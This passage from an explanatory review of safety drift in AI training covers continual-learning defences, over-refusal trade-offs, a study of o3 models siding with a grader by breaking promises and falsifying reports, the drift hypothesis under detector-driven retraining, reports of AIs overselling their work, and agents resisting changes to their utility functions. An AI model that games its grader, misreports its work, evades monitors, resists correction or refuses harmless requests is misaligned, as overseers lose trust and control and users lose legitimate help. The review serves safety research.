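| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |

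The three methods that stored safety examples worked best. They needed only 250 examples for maths or reviews and 500 for code, 5 per cent of the new data. EWC failed to protect safety on maths and lost more than half its accuracy on code. Alssum and colleagues recommend DER, mainly because it also worked well when the new data contained some harmful examples. When the new data was entirely harmless, A-GEM was about as safe as DER and lost less accuracy. The differences on maths are small, though, relative to the standard error, which is about 2 points for a test of 500 problems.

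On maths, DER also reduced unsafe answers from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent on Gemma-2B. LwF did worse than DER on both models and cut Mistral's accuracy from 49.8 to 36.6 per cent. For all three tasks, LwF's unsafe rates on Llama are identical to those in a separate experiment where a tenth of the new data was harmful, which suggests a copying error.

Unnecessary refusals were a larger drawback. In that separate experiment, DER's maths model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3 per cent after plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues do not report this rate for models fine-tuned on harmless data. All their models learned to refuse from one fairly small dataset, so the results may not hold for models with more extensive safety training.

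Nikkumbh and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested two ways of using 47 of their model's own refusals. SafeGrad, which adjusts updates that conflict with the refusals, reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers from 12.7 to 4.4 percentage points. Adding five copies of each refusal to the training data reduced the rise further, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

Repairing a model after drift can go too far in the same way. In one of Seth and colleagues' tests, training on code cut a model's refusal rate from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent. Unlearning, which trains a finished model against harmful content, then raised it to 99.1 per cent, far above the original rate. These rates are averages over prompts that a model should refuse, so they don't measure whether the extra caution also affected harmless requests.

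Some newer methods try to reduce the drawbacks by restricting less of the model. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps the model's confidence close to that of a safe reference on safety-related tokens and leaves other tokens largely unconstrained. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a broader approach, constraining both weights and activations because a change in either can lead to harmful answers.

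Limiting safety drift can reduce performance on the new task, and the size of the reduction depends partly on the data. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects training examples that improve the new task without much effect on other behaviour. For medical questions, most of the useful examples also affected the model's truthfulness and social bias, so limiting this drift reduced medical accuracy. In another setting the two aims did not conflict, and the method gave the best results on the new task and also improved general knowledge.

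### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning can also change why a model behaves safely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

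To separate the two, the researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on either preference.

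Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though using the tool would let it finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. In 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more often with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead set users against company leaders, the results changed comparatively little over training, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to all the documents. Still, the evidence for growth comes from one training run, and the researchers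 had to adjust their documents and training method extensively to get reliable measurements.

This change isn't safety drift as defined here. The run included no safety training, and even the early version broke its promise in at least 24 per cent of cases, so it didn't meet a strict honesty limit to begin with. The experiment also changed what the models believed about the grader, whereas a test for drift changes only the policy's parameters.

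Reward-seeking can still make a test for drift misleading. When the models believed that the grader rewards honesty, the early version broke 24 per cent of its promises and the later version broke 9 per cent, so a test under that belief alone would have made the later version look safer. Under the opposite belief, the later version broke more than twice as many promises as the early one.

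## Should safety be structural or learned?

Penalties and replay are meant to make a policy learn safe behaviour and keep it, while certified regions and guards stay in force regardless of what the policy learns. Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* favours structure, describing "safety as architecture, not as a penalty term". Bista reasons that an agent may accept the penalty for a crash if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if its value estimates are wrong in unfamiliar states. The textbook therefore recommends four layers: a policy that proposes an action, a predictor that estimates its consequences, a safety layer that checks it against the limits, and a monitor that records what the system did.

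Bista does not set the argument out step by step. A version that covers safety drift needs three premises:

1. An update can change any behaviour that depends only on the policy's parameters.
2. Over many updates, some will favour changing the safe behaviour.
3. No test finds every such change.
4. Therefore, safety that has to last needs something that updates cannot alter.

### What an update can reach

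Training could in principle move a policy's parameters anywhere, so it could change any behaviour that depends on them alone, but that doesn't mean such a change is likely.

The same claim holds for protections other than parameters. SafeAdapt's clipping rule is code, as is a guard, and an engineer can delete either. They count as structural because gradient descent does not touch them. "Cannot alter" therefore always refers to a particular process. If a coding agent can write to the files that contain its own guard, the guard is structural with respect to training but not with respect to the agent.

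### Whether updates favour unsafe behaviour

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) starts from this idea and proves a theorem relevant to the argument for structural safety. If a learner's objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to other people, changing which outcomes are labelled harmful does not alter its training at any point, because the calculation never uses those labels.

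Training of this kind takes no account of a safety limit, so an update can make the policy either more or less likely to break it. Training on open ground made the cliff robot faster beside the cliff, but a different reward could have made it slower. The theorem explains why nothing in such training protects the limit, but it does not establish how often an update breaks it.

Whether a policy stays safe depends on how the risk from each update changes over time. Suppose each update has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the limit unnoticed. After 1,000 updates the policy has a 37 per cent chance of still being safe, and this figure keeps falling towards zero. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 0.1 per cent but shrinks by a hundredth of its value with every update, as safe behaviour becomes more firmly established. The risks then add up to only 10 per cent, and the policy has about a 90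 per cent chance of staying safe however long training continues. The premise that some updates favour unsafe behaviour therefore doesn't show that safety will eventually be lost unless the risk also persists.

### Drift that survives correction

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) hypothesise in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep using fixed, unreliable measures to select for alignment. Alignment is broader than compliance with one safety limit and includes a system's goals.

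In the scenario that Clymer and colleagues describe, an agent's behaviour keeps shifting as its long-term memory grows, and developers retrain it whenever their lie detectors go off. Each correction removes only the misalignment that the detectors can find, so the rest builds up. For example, suppose 1 per cent of aligned agents become misaligned at each step, the detectors catch nine in ten of these, and developers replace every agent they catch with an aligned one. After 500 steps, 39 per cent of the agents are misaligned, and the detectors miss all of them.

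Correction may also make detectors less reliable. Clymer and colleagues trained a toy model with four parameters: its capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of a detector that reads the model's internal state. When the detector flags misalignment, training reduces the loss partly by making the model more aligned and partly by making the detector flag less. Even false alarms make the detector less likely to flag misalignment. Small random shifts towards misalignment then accumulate undetected. In the last version of the model, biasing the detector was penalised, and alignment no longer fell to zero. Such a penalty might arise if the detector relied on representations that the model also needs for its work.

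It is less clear why random changes should lead to hidden misalignment. Clymer and colleagues consider a counting argument that depends on three claims: covertly misaligned parameter settings vastly outnumber aligned ones, a path with low loss connects the two regions, and long training tends to end in the larger region. They know of no tests of these claims. They also raise the objection that a system that has the wrong goals and hides them well is in a very specific condition too, so there is no obvious reason for random change to produce one.

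Selection can also slow drift. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, most of those that drifted quickly were caught early, leaving the ones that drifted slowly. The average time before an agent drifted grew in proportion to the number of steps, so the aligned share fell only with the logarithm of that number. This is a borderline case of the calculation above, since risks that shrink in proportion to 1/n have no finite total, but their total after a million steps is only about twice the total after a thousand. When few agents drifted slowly at the start, much more misalignment built up before the rate levelled off.

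The evidence that Clymer and colleagues collected in 2025 is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove safety training, and training models against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that was not trained to be harmless or honest, produced mostly benign chains of thought. Clymer and colleagues also ran their own experiment, fine-tuning two models and testing them on dilemmas where obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. One model hardly drifted. In the other, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis does not predict. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either inaccurate or unproblematic, but think it may fit more capable systems better.

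A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, objected to the assumption that powerful AI will begin aligned and then only need protection. The commenter argued that damage to fine-tuning would normally return a model to the behaviour of its base model, not give it new goals. They also argued that if a system becomes misaligned because developers reward it for completing tasks, the developers have trained it on the wrong goal, which is not drift. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* supports the objection to assuming initial alignment. It reports that current systems oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. This behaviour is not drift if the model never met the required standard of honesty.

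This reply weakens the drift hypothesis more than it weakens the case for structure. If rewards for completing tasks favour crossing a limit, some updates do favour unsafe behaviour, and random change is not needed to explain it.

### Training that strengthens safe behaviour

Updates can also strengthen safe behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. They trained one model on a mixture of 5 per cent these conversations and 95 per cent ordinary reinforcement learning data, and a baseline model on the ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing.

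The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses. The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model improved significantly on none of the ten tests they checked, compared with seven under the original reward.

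The trained model also refused more often than the baseline. It refused 23.9 per cent of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline, and 2.7 per cent of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 per cent. But refusals do not explain the improvement, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only answers in which neither model refused. It is harder to rule out that the model did better because it recognised the tests. It beat the baseline on 14 of 16 tests built from real user traffic, but its average gain was only 3.6 points.

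These results show that reinforcement learning need not erode safe behaviour while developers keep rewarding it. To test whether the behaviour also survives later updates, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows the change in score on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison model is an earlier version from before reinforcement learning.

| Test | Earlier version | Model with trait training |
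|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The medical answers of both models became much worse, as the fine-tuning intended. Outside medicine, the trained model lost far less than the other, though its scores still fell on every test. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the trait data, because a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The test also covers one kind of harmful fine-tuning, not a long series of different updates. The result is decent evidence that the risk per update can fall, but it doesn't show that the risk falls fast enough for safety to last.

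### Would an agent protect its own policy?

A capable agent might resist harmful changes to itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own policy or their utility function, which scores how well things are going. One example is a chess program that discovers a command for replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

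Suppose the program expects a utility of 0.5 per move if it keeps playing properly, and would earn only 0.1 per move by the original standard if it stopped trying to win. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Its choice depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. After the rewrite every move scores 1, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Playing on is worth 5, so the agent rewrites itself.
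- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves whatever it rewrites. Both options look equally good, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its later self will play. The future after a rewrite is worth 1 instead of 5, so the agent leaves its utility function alone.

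Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function. The theorem covers only situations that actually arise. It assumes that the agent knows the effect of every modification, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility depend on the modifications themselves. The agent could still tamper with its inputs. For instance, a chess-playing agent could alter the chessboard program to report wins.

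This result offers little protection against safety drift. Everitt and colleagues' model does not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because it treats a learning algorithm and all its updates as a single fixed policy. The theorem therefore covers changes that an agent chooses, not changes that a training program makes to it. A realistic agent also protects only what its utility function values, so if that function omits a safety limit, the agent has no reason to preserve the limit and may have a reason to disable the guard that enforces it. Hinton has suggested that a caring system able to switch off its care would not want to. Balogh has not shown in general whether the agent in his simulations would keep the mechanism that protects its care.

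### Whether tests can find every change

On the frozen lake, a program can find every unsafe change by checking all eight safety-critical cells after each update. Testing a language model can't guarantee this, because nobody can try every text and the model may detect that it is being tested.

Developers may not need to find every change in behaviour after an update. A limit on the average accident rate allows rare faults, and developers can enforce it with repeated acceptance tests. A hard limit allows no faults, so the argument for structural safety is strongest when a hard limit applies to a system too large to check. Structural safeguards are also hardest to build for these systems, because nobody can fully list their dangerous states or actions.

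### Limits that nobody specified

Learned behaviour can extend to cases that nobody specified, which structural safeguards do not cover. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on trait data about health alone, and it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A structural guard that checked medical advice would not have affected how the model writes code.

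One reply is that structural limits can be coarse. Developers who cannot define a harmful sentence can still deny an agent network access, so that it cannot send data outside, no matter what it writes. Such limits also block harmless uses, but they do not require anyone to foresee the particular misuse.

Structure can also protect a learned judgement. In Balogh's simulated world, an agent earns reward for its own task while people ask it for water. A separate network learns how acceptable each action is for the people it affects, and the agent's own reward cannot change that network. The policy may choose only actions that the network scores at 1/2 or higher. In a second experiment, the agent prepares a spoken response, and further training may change the internal representation from which it judges harm. The program accepts an update only if the old judgements can still be recovered from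 the new representation with a set margin. Balogh deliberately used training that pulled a harmful and a harmless response closer together, but the protected agents completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word.

However, the guarantee covers only worlds the designer has described in advance. The water world needs 27 combinations of situation and action, and Balogh shows that these become too coarse once the agent must handle two requests or a limited stock of water.

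### Limits that leave no good policy

When SafeAdapt's box excludes a policy that is both safe and good at the new task, the box is at fault, and a larger region or a guard may recover the policy. The problem with the shield that never lets the lake player cross slippery ice is a conflict between the task and the limit. A learned policy would take some risk, with the amount depending on the rewards, whereas with a shield the developers decide how to resolve the conflict.

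When every available action does harm, Balogh's rule permits only the least harmful ones. For example, a missed request for water scores 0.2 and poisoning scores 0, so an agent that can only offer poisoned water lets the request lapse. The rule prevents a deadlock, but somebody has to rank the harms beforehand.

A guard may also keep a bad policy running without fixing it. Bista illustrates this with invented figures for a program that routes network traffic. In heavy traffic, 95 per cent of the learned policy's delays are below 31.8 milliseconds. Adding a guard lowers that threshold to 24.6 milliseconds, which still misses the target, and the guard has to intervene 38 times. Retraining the policy with a stronger limit on delay lowers it to 18.7 milliseconds, with nine interventions. Bista's case for architecture therefore includes training, which makes forbidden actions rare, while the structure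 handles those that remain.

### Keeping the letter of a limit

A policy can obey a rule at every step and still defeat the rule's purpose. Suppose the water in Balogh's world is poisoned and someone's request for water expires in two steps. The agent could replace the water now and serve clean water on the next step. If it does its own task instead, a guard that checks only for immediate harm permits this, because nobody is harmed yet. On the next step, the agent can only poison the person or miss the deadline. The guard permits missing the deadline as the lesser harm, so the person gets no water even though every action passed the check.

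The remedy is to base the limit on what an action leaves possible, as shields do. Balogh scores each action by the worst harm that the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding after taking it. Under this rule, doing the agent's own task scores 0.2 from the start, and only replacing the water passes. The protected agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. When Balogh removed the lookahead, avoidable lapses returned.

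Looking ahead requires a correct model of the world, and a capable learner may find places where the model is wrong. Training makes this more likely if the reward depends on what the guard or another checker allows, because updates then reinforce whatever the checker fails to block. *Reinforcement Learning* describes learning from a checker without learning to exploit its blind spots as an open problem. The textbook suggests subtracting the checker's uncertainty from the reward, but this is a soft penalty and has the weakness that led Bista to recommend architecture. Developers could instead keep one checker out of training, so that no update rewards the policy for fooling it, but the policy then couldn't learn from that checker's corrections.

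### Mistaken limits

Training cannot change a structural guard, even when the limit it enforces is wrong. Suppose a guard makes a delivery robot stop whenever a person is within two metres. If somebody walks past while the robot is on a railway crossing, the guard stops it on the rails. A policy that had learned caution from experience might learn to clear the crossing first.

Learned safety can have the same fault, which gets worse as the safety becomes more durable. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to change that function. It resists because a later self with different goals would serve its present goals less well, and the same reason keeps it from damaging itself. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that methods for entrenching good traits could also lock in undesired ones.

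The results are partly reassuring. Under a prompt that steered it towards harmful medical guidance, the trait-trained model's score on health tests fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Under a prompt that encouraged careful guidance, the two models improved by almost the same amount. So the training made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it harder to steer towards better answers. But neither prompt tested whether developers could correct a mistaken trait, which would require working against the training.

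An explicit limit is easier to correct than a learned trait. Engineers can read the two-metre rule, see why it fails on a crossing and rewrite it, whereas a mistaken trait has no single location in the parameters. The limit therefore needs protection from training and from the agent, but not from the people responsible for it. One risk is that anyone with the authority to correct the limit can also relax it when it becomes inconvenient.
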